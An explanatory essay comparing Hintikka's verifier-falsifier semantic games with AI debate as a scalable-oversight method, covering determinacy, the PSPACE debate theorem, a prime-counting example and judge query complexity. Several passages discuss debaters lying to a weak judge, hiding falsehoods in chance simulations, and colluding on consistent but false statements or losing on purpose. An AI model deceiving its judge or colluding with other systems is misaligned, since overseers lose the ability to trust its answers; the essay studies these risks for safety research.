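# Hintikka's verifier-falsifier game as a model for AI debate, and where imperfect information breaks it

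## The two games: how Hintikka's players settle truth and how AI debaters face a judge

Game-theoretical semantics defines truth for sentences of formal logic through a game in which a verifier defends the sentence and a falsifier attacks it. The sentence is true if the verifier has a way of winning whatever the falsifier does. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka introduced the basic framework in 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009). AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on work that people find too hard to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and the training rewards the system the judge picks as the winner.

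In Hintikka's game, the defender of a true sentence has a winning strategy. Perhaps an AI system arguing for a true answer in a debate has a similar guarantee, in which case training would push both systems towards honesty. Whether this inference is sound depends on how closely the two games match and on what happens where they differ.

On the surface, the two games match well. In each, two players with opposed aims start from a large claim and choose which part of it to look at next, until they reach something small enough to check. A single play therefore follows one branch of a very large tree. Northeastern University's course page *Formal Two-Party Debates* even defines a semantic game (Hintikka's game for a given sentence) as a two-party debate, with the proponent as verifier and the opponent as falsifier. In this version, Alice and Bob first state whether they think a claim is true.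 If they disagree, each plays the side they believe in. If they agree, one of them, chosen at random, must play devil's advocate and cannot lose a point.

The likeness between the two games does not show that one came from the other. In *AI safety via debate*, the founding paper on AI debate, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) report that they found the idea while trying to understand amplification, a training scheme in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the parts to an AI system. Their theoretical case comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) find an earlier form of the idea in 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, abstract computers that alternate between "there is" steps and "for every" steps.

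### The rules of the semantic game

Hintikka's game requires a first-order sentence and a model. A first-order sentence uses "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is" to combine atomic statements. These are simple statements about objects, such as R(a, b), which means "a stands in relation R to b". A model specifies the objects and which atomic statements are true of them. At each step, the main logical word of the current sentence determines who moves.

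| Form of the sentence | Who moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Verifier | She picks A or B, and play continues with her pick |
| There is an x such that A(x) | Verifier | She picks an object for x, and play continues with A |
| A and B | Falsifier | He picks A or B, and play continues with his pick |
| For every x, A(x) | Falsifier | He picks an object for x, and play continues with A |
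| Not A | Nobody | The players swap roles, and play continues with A |
| Atomic, such as R(a, b) | Nobody | Play ends; the verifier wins if R(a, b) holds in the model, otherwise the falsifier wins |

The player who needs only one part of a sentence to win chooses the part. One false part makes an "and" sentence false, so the attacker chooses. One true part makes an "or" sentence true, so the defender chooses. "For every" works like a long "and" over all the objects in the model, and "there is" works like a long "or".

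Negation makes the players swap roles. In the game for "it is not the case that there is an x with R(x, x)", they swap first, so the original falsifier becomes the verifier and must produce an object that stands in R to itself. If the model has no such object, he fails, and the original verifier wins.

These rules took shape over several decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, C. S. Peirce suggested in an 1898 lecture that the difference between "every" and "some" is who chooses the object. In the late 1950s Leon Henkin used a game to interpret infinitely long sentences, which the standard definition of truth cannot handle. Hintikka then extended the game to "and" and "or", and added the role swap for "not".

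### One sentence on two models

The sentence ∀x∃y R(x, y) means "for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)". Take a model with three objects, 1, 2 and 3, where R(x, y) means "an arrow runs from x to y" and the only arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. The falsifier picks x first, because "for every" comes first in the sentence. If he picks 3, the verifier picks 1 for y and wins, because an arrow runs from 3 to 1. If he picks 1, she can win with 2, and if he picks 2, she can win with 3. She has a winning answer to each of his choices, so the sentence is true in this model.

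Suppose we delete the arrow from 3 to 1. The falsifier now picks 3. No arrow leaves 3, so the verifier loses whether she picks 1, 2 or 3. The sentence is therefore false in this second model.

A single play is poor evidence of whether the sentence is true in either model. With three choices of x and three of y, there are nine possible plays. In the first model the sentence is true, but the verifier wins only three of them. She loses, for example, if the falsifier picks 1 and she carelessly answers 3. In the second model the sentence is false, but she still wins two of the nine, for example when a careless falsifier picks 1 and she answers 2. Hintikka's definition therefore depends on whether a player has a winning strategy, a rule for choosing moves that wins against every possible play by the opponent, rather than on who wins a particular play.

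For ∀x∃y R(x, y), a strategy for the verifier is a function f that gives her answer f(x) to each x the falsifier might pick. With three objects there are 27 such functions. In the first model, only the function with f(1) = 2, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 1 wins every time. Logicians call such a function a Skolem function, which supplies a witness for "there is" given the objects already chosen for the "for every" words before it. The falsifier's winning strategy in the second model is simpler, since he moves first and only has to pick 3.

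Longer sentences need more functions. ∀x∃y∀z∃w R(x, y, z, w) is true in a model if there are two functions f and g such that R(a, f(a), c, g(a, c)) holds for every a and c the falsifier could choose. It is false if the falsifier has an opening object a and a function h such that R(a, b, h(b), d) fails for every b and d the verifier could choose. The order of the quantifiers also matters. In ∃y∀x R(x, y) the verifier has to choose y before she sees x, so her Skolem function is just a single object. To win, she needs an object that receives an arrow from all three, and neither model has one.

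Hintikka connected the game with the human activities of seeking and finding, an idea he took from Wittgenstein's language-games. But the definition of truth does not require anyone to seek or find anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his logic describes truth here as a matter of combinatorics, meaning that functions with the right properties either exist or they don't. The definition puts no limit on how long it would take to find them, which matters a great deal when the players are computers.

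### Agreement with Tarski, and why one player can always win

Logicians already had a definition of truth when Hintikka proposed his. Alfred Tarski's definition, from the early 1930s, removes the logical words from a sentence one at a time, without using players. Removing "for every" from ∀x∃y R(x, y) leaves ∃y R(a, y), which must be true for every object a that replaces x. Removing "there is" then leaves R(a, b), which for each a must hold for some object b.

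The two definitions agree if one accepts the axiom of choice: for any first-order sentence and any model, the verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true in Tarski's sense. The axiom allows one to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets at once, without a rule for picking. The proof needs it to handle the quantifier "for every". Suppose that for each object a, the verifier has at least one winning strategy in the rest of the game after the falsifier picks a. To win the whole game, she needs a combined strategy in which she waits for a and then plays a winning strategy for that a. Writing this down means selecting one strategy for every a in advance, which requires infinitely many selections if the model is infinite.

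Given the other standard axioms, the agreement between Hintikka's and Tarski's definitions of truth is equivalent to the axiom of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on logic and games plays down this result. It explains that the axiom is needed because Hintikka's strategies give exactly one move for each situation, and that strategies that can leave several moves open would translate Tarski's definition more naturally. Hintikka, by contrast, thought the single-valued version was the right account of truth and that it vindicated the axiom. The dispute makes no difference on a finite model, or in a debate with finitely many possible statements, because the verifier can then make her selections one by one.

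Semantic games for first-order sentences are always determined, which is more useful for the comparison with debate. A game is determined if one of the players has a winning strategy. Both players cannot have one, because if they played those strategies against each other, both would have to win. Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913 that one player must have a winning strategy in every finite game where one side wins and the other loses, as long as both players see all the moves.

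Suppose the falsifier has no winning strategy from the opening position. If it is his move, he cannot move to a position from which he has one, because he would then have had one from the start. If it is the verifier's move, at least one of her options must leave him without one, because otherwise he would also have had one from the start. The same holds at every later position he reaches without a winning strategy, so the verifier can keep choosing moves that leave him without one until the game ends. This is a winning strategy for her, because he has not won at the last position and the game has no draws.

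To follow that strategy, she has to know which position she is in, so the result depends on her seeing every earlier move. David Gale and Frank Stewart extended the result in 1953 to games with no fixed limit on length, provided every play produces a winner after finitely many moves, but their theorem has the same requirement.

Determinacy makes Hintikka's "not" behave like ordinary negation. Sandu (2013), in *Games and Logic*, uses it to derive the principle that every first-order sentence is either true or false in a given model. If the verifier has no winning strategy for a sentence, the falsifier has one. Negation swaps the players' roles, so the falsifier's strategy becomes a winning strategy for the defender of the negated sentence.

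### How an AI debate runs

The simplest version of AI debate, as Irving and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

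The judge needs instructions for choosing a winner, and "AI Safety via Debate" suggests rewarding whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debates are for training. Once the systems have learned to play well, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer.

Their example is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument the debaters pick out, never a full list of considerations for and against each destination. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered Bali by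 switching to Hawaii, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

So the judge only has to choose between competing solutions, not solve the problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) starts from this point and measures how little of a debate's transcript a judge needs to inspect. In the versions of debate that theorists study, the debaters keep splitting a claim until they reach a leaf claim, the last and smallest one, which the judge decides directly. Li and colleagues model the judge's decision as an oracle, a black box that returns yes or no for any question. In that idealised setting, the oracle settles a leaf claim roughly as the model settles an atomic sentence in Hintikka's game.

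The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that both debaters would try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by departing alone. They also hope that self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, can find approximate equilibria, and that debaters at equilibrium would be about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures. In the semantic game, it follows from Hintikka's definition that the defender of a true sentence can always win. Irving and colleagues describe their central claim as empirical in any particular setting, which makes it a hypothesis about particular debaters and judges.

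The players' motives also differ between the two games. Logicians have had trouble explaining what the verifier is trying to achieve. Hintikka proposed thinking of her as oneself and of the falsifier as a hostile Nature. The encyclopedia entry on logic and games finds this story unconvincing and suggests that it might be better to regard the verifier's winning strategy as a kind of proof. The mathematics is the same either way, because a Skolem function exists or fails to exist whatever anyone wants. In AI debate, however, motives matter, because the designers hope to get honest answers from two systems by making each of them want to win.

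### Four complexity classes

Results about debate use complexity classes, which group yes-or-no problems by how the resources an algorithm needs grow with the input length n.

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
- **NP** contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, however hard that proof may be to find.
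- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and perfect play in turn-limited Go is one of them.
- **NEXP** is the exponential counterpart of NP, with proofs that may be exponentially long and a checker that may take exponentially long to read them.

The University of Washington's *Review of Basic Computational Complexity* defines P as the problems solvable in time n^k for some k, and NEXP as those that a nondeterministic machine (one that may guess) can solve in time 2^(n^k). Each class in the list contains the ones before it. Whether P and NP are different is still an open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the exponential time hypothesis, with a result that the company checked in the proof-checking software Lean. The hypothesis held that the running time of every algorithm for the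 satisfiability problem, a standard test case in NP, grows exponentially. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a news report, calls this an important step towards settling P versus NP.

Irving and colleagues use complexity classes as an analogy for levels of supervision. P corresponds to questions the judge can answer alone, and NP to questions where the judge can check a supplied answer. PSPACE corresponds to questions that a polynomial-time judge can decide by listening to optimal debaters. NEXP corresponds to debates in which some answers are hidden from some of the speakers.

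### Imperfect information and other kinds of ignorance

A game has perfect information if each player, when moving, knows every earlier move, and imperfect information otherwise. Game theorists express imperfect information as a limit on strategies. Sandu groups the histories that a player cannot tell apart and requires the player's strategy to prescribe the same move in each.

Suppose that in the three-arrow model the verifier has to pick y without seeing which x the falsifier picked. The rules, the arrows and the nine possible plays stay the same, but her strategy now has to give the same y for every x. The only function that won for her before, with f(1) = 2, f(2) = 3 and f(3) = 1, gives a different y for each x, so she no longer has a winning strategy. The falsifier doesn't have one either, because she can still beat any x he picks with a lucky guess. Independence-friendly logic, which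 Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu introduced in 1989, adds a slash to the notation of first-order logic to mark choices like this one, made without seeing an earlier move.

Other kinds of ignorance can look much the same from the outside, so they are easy to confuse. At least four come up in discussions of debate, and they need different treatment.

**A player has not seen the opponent's move.** This is the case just described, and it is imperfect information in the strict sense. Debate has it if the designers let both debaters speak at once. Irving and colleagues consider a variant in which Alice and Bob write their statements simultaneously in each round, knowing only the earlier rounds, to remove any advantage from going first. They acknowledge that the game may then become noisier or harder to learn, and that one can no longer speak simply of optimal play.

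**Copies of one player cannot see each other.** This also counts as imperfect information in the strict sense, although the hidden moves belong to the player's own side. The standard example, used by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is bridge, in which two partners share a single interest but cannot see each other's cards. An older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* shows that such a player can still have a winning strategy. Suppose the verifier has to choose 0 or 1 twice, wins if the two choices match, and cannot remember the first choice when she makes the second. She can always win by choosing 0 both times. This kind of ignorance hurts a player only when the right move depends on what she cannot see. In debate, it arises by design. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debate experiments with human contractors, includes the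 idea of cross-examination, in which a debater questions copies of the opponent that cannot see one another's answers.

**A debater cannot compute the right move.** In chess both players see the whole board and remember every move, yet neither can calculate perfect play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether White has a winning strategy from a given position on an n × n board. An algorithm can always answer this in principle, and the only difficulty is the resources it needs. Irving and colleagues remark that limits on computing power and model capacity can make perfect-information games such as chess, Go and debate behave somewhat like imperfect-information games. This seems a fair description of how such players behave, but the games still have perfect information. The winning strategy still exists, and showing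 the debater every earlier move would not help, because the debater has already seen them all. Theorists handle the problem by changing the standard of success. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) requires the side with the correct answer to have a strategy that does well against every opponent and, unlike Hintikka's definition, requires that strategy to run within a fixed time limit.

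**The judge lacks the facts.** Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. Suppose that both debaters saw it land. Neither is missing any information about the game, and each knows every move the other has made. Only the judge lacks information, and the judge is part of the rule that decides who wins, not a player. One could redraw the game with the judge as a third player who moves last with a partial view. That would be a game of imperfect information, but a different game from the one the two debaters play. The first experiment on AI debate created such a gap on purpose. The debaters saw a whole image of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the few pixels they chose to reveal. The experiment used debaters who know more than the judge as a stand-in for debaters who think better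 than the judge. Hintikka's game does not have this problem, because the facts of the model settle the atomic sentence directly and no one has to be convinced.

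## The case for reading debate as a verifier-falsifier game

A debate can be written as a logical formula of a kind that Hintikka's rules already cover. Irving and colleagues reach the formula by replacing the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that reads the question and the debaters' statements and returns true or false. They also give the debaters unlimited computing power. The only thing left to specify is who chooses each statement.

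Suppose Alice makes a single statement x about a question q and wants H to return true. She can succeed exactly when ∃x H(q, x). If Bob may then reply with a statement y and wants H to return false, she can succeed exactly when ∃x∀y H(q, x, y), because she needs an x for which H returns true whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds a quantifier.

| Statements | Condition for Alice to be able to win | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
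|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(q) | P | Supervised learning, where people supply the answers |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Reinforcement learning, where people score the system's answers |
| 2 | ∃x∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P | Games of two rounds |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀∀x₁… H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | ΣₙP | Games of n rounds |
| Polynomial in the length of q | ∃x₀∀x₁… H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

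Σ₂P and ΣₙP are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of classes between NP and PSPACE with one rung for each extra quantifier.

Any row can be read as a semantic game with the same players, moves and winning condition as Hintikka's. The model's objects are all the statements that the rules allow, and its only atomic relation is H. Alice is the verifier because she chooses wherever the formula has "there is", and Bob is the falsifier because he chooses wherever it has "for every". Once they have filled in every variable, only an atomic statement is left, and H settles it.

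The quantifiers alternate because criticism can itself be criticized. An answer may have a flaw that the judge can't see, so a second system points it out, but that objection may also be flawed, and so on. The claim that "there is an answer to which there is no objection to which there is no rebuttal" can be written as ∃x¬∃y¬∃z H(q, x, y, z), which is equivalent to ∃x∀y∃z H(q, x, y, z). Each "not" is one of Hintikka's role swaps, since whoever raises an objection has to defend it. Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr (2021), in *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning*, describe two-player games in general by the same pattern, in which, unless the game is already over, the player to move can win if there is a move after which the other player cannot.

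### Why optimal debate can decide any PSPACE problem

Irving and colleagues' main theorem covers the last row of the table. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements gives the correct answer. Their short proof relies on a result in Michael Sipser's textbook. For every PSPACE problem, one can choose a judge H and a polynomial number of quantifiers so that the answer to q is "yes" exactly when ∃x₀∀x₁… H(q, x₀, x₁, …) is true. Alice can win the debate in front of H exactly when that formula is true, so the winner under optimal play reveals the answer.

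*Debate is efficient with your time* sketches the hard part as a kind of debate. Suppose a program's full state fits in m bits. The program has at most 2^m possible states, so if it ever stops, it does so within 2^m steps. Alice claims the program ends by printing "yes". The judge cannot run it for that long, so Alice gives its state halfway through the run. Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. With m = 100, the run could have more than 10³⁰ steps, but the debate needs only 100 rounds.

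Debates of this kind cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm can work out who would win by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory for each. This is slow but needs only polynomial space.

The variables in a quantified Boolean formula can only be 0 or 1. Deciding whether such a formula is true is the standard PSPACE problem, because one can translate every other PSPACE problem into it in polynomial time. Evaluating the formula is also a semantic game on a model with two objects, 0 and 1, and one atomic relation, "v is 1". For example, ∀x∃y((x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)) means that for each x there is a y with the opposite value.

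If the falsifier sets x to 1, the verifier sets y to 0. The falsifier then chooses one of the two brackets. If he chooses (x ∨ y), the verifier picks x, which is 1, and wins. If he chooses (¬x ∨ ¬y), she picks ¬y and they swap roles, so he has to defend "y is 1" and loses. If he sets x to 0 instead, she can win in a similar way by setting y to 1, so the formula is true.

In the semantic game, the players continue until they reach a single variable, but in a debate about this formula, Alice and Bob could stop after choosing x and y and let H evaluate the expression in brackets. So the designer of a debate can decide how much of the game to leave to the judge, as long as the judge can do that part correctly in the time available.

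Irving and colleagues don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the ability of the systems and of their training limits what debate can do, rather than the judge's feedback. They also note that the halving method fails for simulations that involve chance. Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no single step to object to. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes the theorem hold again, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

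### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the number of primes up to some large limit. In a smaller case, suppose Alice claims there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she has to say how her total divides between the lower and upper halves of the range, and Bob names the half where her count is wrong.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob names |
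|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice now has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge has checked four additions and tested one number.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime in a different split of seven, such as 5 + 2, but Bob would then have picked the half with the wrong count. Two correct counts can't add up to an incorrect total, so at least one of the two counts is always wrong. If Alice had said six, she could have given the true split every time, and Bob would have had no false count to pick.

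In Hintikka's terms, the claim "there are six primes from 0 to 15" means that there are numbers a and b, adding up to six, such that there are a primes from 0 to 7 and b primes from 8 to 15. Alice supplies a and b, as the verifier does for "there are". Bob then chooses which of the two smaller claims to continue with, as the falsifier does for "and".

A debate over the numbers below 2ⁿ takes n rounds, so about a million numbers take 20 rounds. The fastest exact method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ for n = 100. The judge doesn't have to do this work, but Alice still has to know the counts and Bob has to know which half is wrong, so the theorem needs debaters without computing limits.

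### How one path can stand for the whole tree

The full tree for this debate has 31 ranges, from 0 to 15 at the top down to the sixteen single numbers, and the debate visited five of them. Irving and colleagues argue that this is enough because strong opponents chose the path. The reason for an answer is the whole tree of arguments and counterarguments, which is too large to show anyone, but a single path chosen this way is evidence about the whole tree. They compare it with Go, where an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is stronger from one game between them, even if the amateur could not assess any particular move.

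This argument requires whichever side has a winning strategy to use it. Suppose Alice wins. If her claim had been false, Bob would have had a winning strategy and used it, so she would have lost. Her claim is therefore true. This inference relies on Bob's ability to defeat a false claim, and Alice's skill plays no part in it.

A win for the verifier is much weaker evidence that the sentence is true if the players are careless. If both players move at random in the arrow examples of the previous section, the verifier is only 1.5 times as likely to win in the model where the sentence is true as in the one where it is false.

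Longer debates also need more reliable players. Suppose that in the prime debate Bob has a 5% chance in each round of naming a half that Alice counted correctly. One slip loses him the debate, because she can tell the truth from then on. He would catch the lie 81% of the time over four rounds, but only 36% of the time over 20.

The path must also concern one fixed claim. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a liar and an honest debater took turns revealing six pixels in total to an algorithmic judge. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Irving and colleagues explain that the path has fewer arguments to cover when the position is declared. A semantic game always meets this condition, because the sentence is fixed before anyone moves.

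Later theory defines success in much the same way. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* restates a debate protocol as a family of zero-sum games, one for each input, in which the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts. It requires that the correct side can do well against every opponent. This matches Hintikka's definition of truth, except that the correct side has a high chance of winning rather than a guaranteed win. The paper uses this to justify training by self-play, since the debater with the correct answer can always secure the higher expected payoff.

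### The debates that Northeastern built on Hintikka's game

Karl Lieberherr's group at Northeastern University explicitly started from Hintikka's game. Abdelmeged's (2014) dissertation under Lieberherr, *Organizing Computational Problem Solving Communities via Collusion-Resistant Semantic Game Tournaments*, proposes using semantic games for problem-solving competitions where competitors test each other and the organiser has little to check. Its historical model is a 1535 contest in which the mathematicians Tartaglia and Fior set each other 30 cubic equations. Anyone could check a solution by substituting it into the equation. Answers to modern problems can be harder to check. For example, if a program reports that a long logical formula has no solution, checking the report may be as hard as solving the original problem.

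One of Abdelmeged's examples is MAX-SAT, the problem of making as many clauses of a formula true as possible. The claim is that every formula has an assignment of truth values that no other assignment beats. The falsifier chooses a formula, the verifier proposes an assignment, and the falsifier then offers a rival assignment. The organiser only has to count the clauses that each assignment makes true.

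Suppose the falsifier offers the three clauses "a", "not a" and "b". If the verifier makes a true and b false, she satisfies one clause. The falsifier makes a and b both true, satisfies two, and wins. The claim is still true, since every formula has a best assignment, and the verifier lost only through her own mistake. For this reason, the group's page on *Side-Choosing Games (SCGs)* treats success by one side as an indication that the claim is true or false, not as a proof.

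The way an organiser formalises a claim determines how much the players settle and how much the organiser must check. Abdelmeged points out that one could drop the last quantifier from the MAX-SAT claim and make "this assignment is the best" an atomic statement. The game would be shorter, but the organiser would have to check on their own that no better assignment exists. Irving and colleagues' table has the same trade-off, since each quantifier the debaters don't play out leaves more for H to decide.

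Negation can also shift work from the organiser to the players. Suppose the verifier has to solve any solvable formula the falsifier supplies. The organiser would then have to check that the formula is solvable. Abdelmeged avoids this by rewriting the claim as "either the formula has no solution, or here is one". A verifier who suspects the formula is unsolvable chooses "no solution", the players swap roles, and the original falsifier has to produce a solution or lose.

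#### Weak and colluding players

A single semantic game gives a player only one chance to expose an opponent's weakness, so Abdelmeged designed a simplified version in which players submit programs that may offer several values for each variable. The score is the share of the resulting games that the verifier wins. Each program plays against itself to determine its side, and is dropped from the tournament if this doesn't determine one.

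Colluding players are harder to deal with. They can recognise each other through their moves, for example by using agreed variable names, and lose on purpose. In Abdelmeged's illustration, three players all know how to defend a true claim. Each pair plays twice, switching sides, so one player is always devil's advocate. Player 3 deliberately loses to Player 2 while defending the side Player 3 believes in.

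| Player | Wins | Losses | Wins against an opponent on their chosen side | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A fault is a loss on the side the player chose freely. The other three measures rank Player 2 alone in first place, even though Player 1 made no mistake and had no part in the fixed game. Players 1 and 2 tie when we count faults instead.

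Abdelmeged proves a general result about all rankings in which an extra win never hurts a player and an extra loss never helps. Such a ranking protects players from games outside their control if and only if the order of any two players depends only on games in which one of them committed a fault. This keeps colluders from pushing an honest player down, but they can still spare one another, since a mistake counts as a fault only if an opponent exploits it. So the tournament, like the one-path argument, depends on having at least one opponent who is able and willing to refute a bad claim. Irving and colleagues rely on the zero-sum payoff to make debaters willing, and warn that if both debaters could earn a reward for seeming honest, they might collude on statements that are consistent but false.

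#### What happened in the classroom and in self-play

The group also used these games in teaching, where, according to *Side-Choosing Games for Human Computation and Education*, it called them debates. In *SCG-Teach*, Abdelmeged and Lieberherr (2013) report using different versions over five years. In a 2012 algorithms course, students debated on an online class forum and enforced the rules themselves. They found the correct solution in all three competitions, one of which was to find the input that makes a well-known matching algorithm run longest. The debates sometimes gave away too much of the homework, so the instructors began to hold back the end of a revealing debate until after the deadline.

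This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it is the instructors' own account and there was no comparison class. The instructors could also recognise a correct solution, whereas AI debate has to work for a judge who can't.

Lieberherr's group later replaced the students with programs that learn by self-play. Xu and colleagues' system, Persephone, turns a first-order sentence into a semantic game and trains on it with an adapted AlphaZero, the program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Irving and colleagues name AlphaZero as a model for training debaters, so Persephone is close to their proposal without the human judge. *Learning Self-Game-Play Agents for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) had already used Hintikka's approach to turn optimisation problems into games for self-play.

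One of the problems is to find the highest rung of a ladder from which a jar survives a fall, with a limited number of jars and test drops. The proponent names a rung to test, and the opponent says whether the jar breaks. Four jars and four drops can distinguish 16 cases, but only if the first drop splits them eight and eight, because the remaining three drops can distinguish at most eight. Xu and colleagues explain their notation with a play in which both players make mistakes. The proponent splits the cases five and eleven, and the opponent continues with the five, although continuing with the eleven could have refuted the proponent.

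Xu and colleagues found that training worked better with network designs that treat the two roles differently, because the verifier and the falsifier often choose from different sets of moves. AlphaZero can treat Black as White with the colours reversed, but a semantic game usually has no such symmetry. For debate, Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both debaters so that neither is stronger, but one debater's job can still be harder than the other's.

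### How little the judge has to read

A judge who works in polynomial time may still have to read far more than any person would. *Debate is efficient with your time* therefore counts the bits that the judge reads. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to always reach the correct answer when the honest debater plays well. This measure ignores the length of the transcript and lets the judge choose what to read next based on the bits already read.

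The formal definition of debate uses the same alternating quantifiers. Suppose Alice argues that f(x) = 0, Bob argues that f(x) = 1, and Alice goes first. If f(x) is 1, then for every message from Alice there must be a reply from Bob, and so on to the end, such that the judge sides with Bob. If f(x) is 0, there must be a message from Alice such that for every reply from Bob, and so on, the judge sides with her. For any judge and input x, exactly one of these conditions on the messages holds, so one debater always has a winning strategy.

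One of the paper's protocols is a semantic game, though the paper doesn't call it one. A circuit of two-input AND and OR gates computes f from the input bits, and the debaters start at the output. At an AND gate, Alice points to an input she says is 0, and at an OR gate, Bob points to an input he says is 1. These are Hintikka's rules for "and" and "or", with Alice as the falsifier of "f(x) = 1". When they reach an input bit, the judge looks it up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and then the input bit, so the query complexity is at most the circuit's depth plus one.

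For deep circuits, another protocol lets the judge read fewer bits. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(size) bits, where size is the number of gates, and then the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total. The paper calls this cross-examination, although it does not involve questioning copies of a debater that cannot see each other's answers.

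The main theorem applies this trick to the judge. The judge in the PSPACE theorem is a circuit of polynomial size, so Alice can write out its calculation and Bob can point to a single faulty gate. A new judge reads only that gate. Because the circuit's size is polynomial, the number of bits read grows in proportion to log n for an input of n bits. Conversely, if a judge needs only a constant multiple of log n bits, then only polynomially many places in the transcript can matter, and the debaters can leave out the rest. The functions with logarithmic query complexity are therefore exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a hint of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input.

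The judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer depends on every input bit, the judge must be able to reach each of them, which takes at least log₂ n bits. Even a randomised judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂ n − 3 bits. Proving that some problem in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits would be a breakthrough, because it would show that the problem needs circuits with at least 8n gates. The best bound the paper cites is about 5n.

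For an input of a million bits, the paper gives around 20 queries, which is close to the minimum, however hard the problem is. If the original judge needed a circuit with n² gates, or a trillion, the paper's formula would give 43. The judge would still read very little, but Alice would have to write a trillion values and Bob would have to find the wrong one. The paper leaves open how the bounds change for debaters with limited computing power, and whether debates between real language models behave this way. A bit is also a different unit from a human judgement. Li and colleagues count a protocol's questions to the oracle that represents human judgement, which is closer to what a company would have to pay for.

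### The two games part by part

This table compares the semantic game with AI debate, and its last column marks where the match depends on a condition or fails.

| Semantic game | AI debate | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and a model | A question, a proposed answer and the allowed statements | Yes, if the rules turn the debate into a formula |
| Verifier | Debater who defends the answer | Yes |
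| Falsifier | Debater who attacks the answer | Yes |
| Verifier picks an object for "there is" | Alice makes a statement, such as her split of a count | Yes |
| Falsifier picks an object for "for every" | Bob picks a reply | Yes |
| Falsifier picks one part of an "and" | Bob names the half that he disputes | Yes |
| Players swap roles at "not" | A debater who raises an objection has to defend it | Partly, since the debaters keep their overall sides |
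| Atomic statement | Leaf claim | Yes |
| The model settles the atomic statement | The judge decides the leaf claim | Only if the judge is always right |
| The verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true | The defender wins under optimal play exactly when the answer is correct | Yes, for the judge H in the PSPACE theorem |
| One player always has a winning strategy | One debater always has a winning strategy | Yes, if the debaters take turns, see every statement and cannot draw |
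| A Skolem function exists | A debater learns a strategy | Partly, since the debater has to find the strategy |
| Models with infinitely many objects | None, because statements have a maximum length | **No match** |
| None | Both debaters give the same answer | **No match** |
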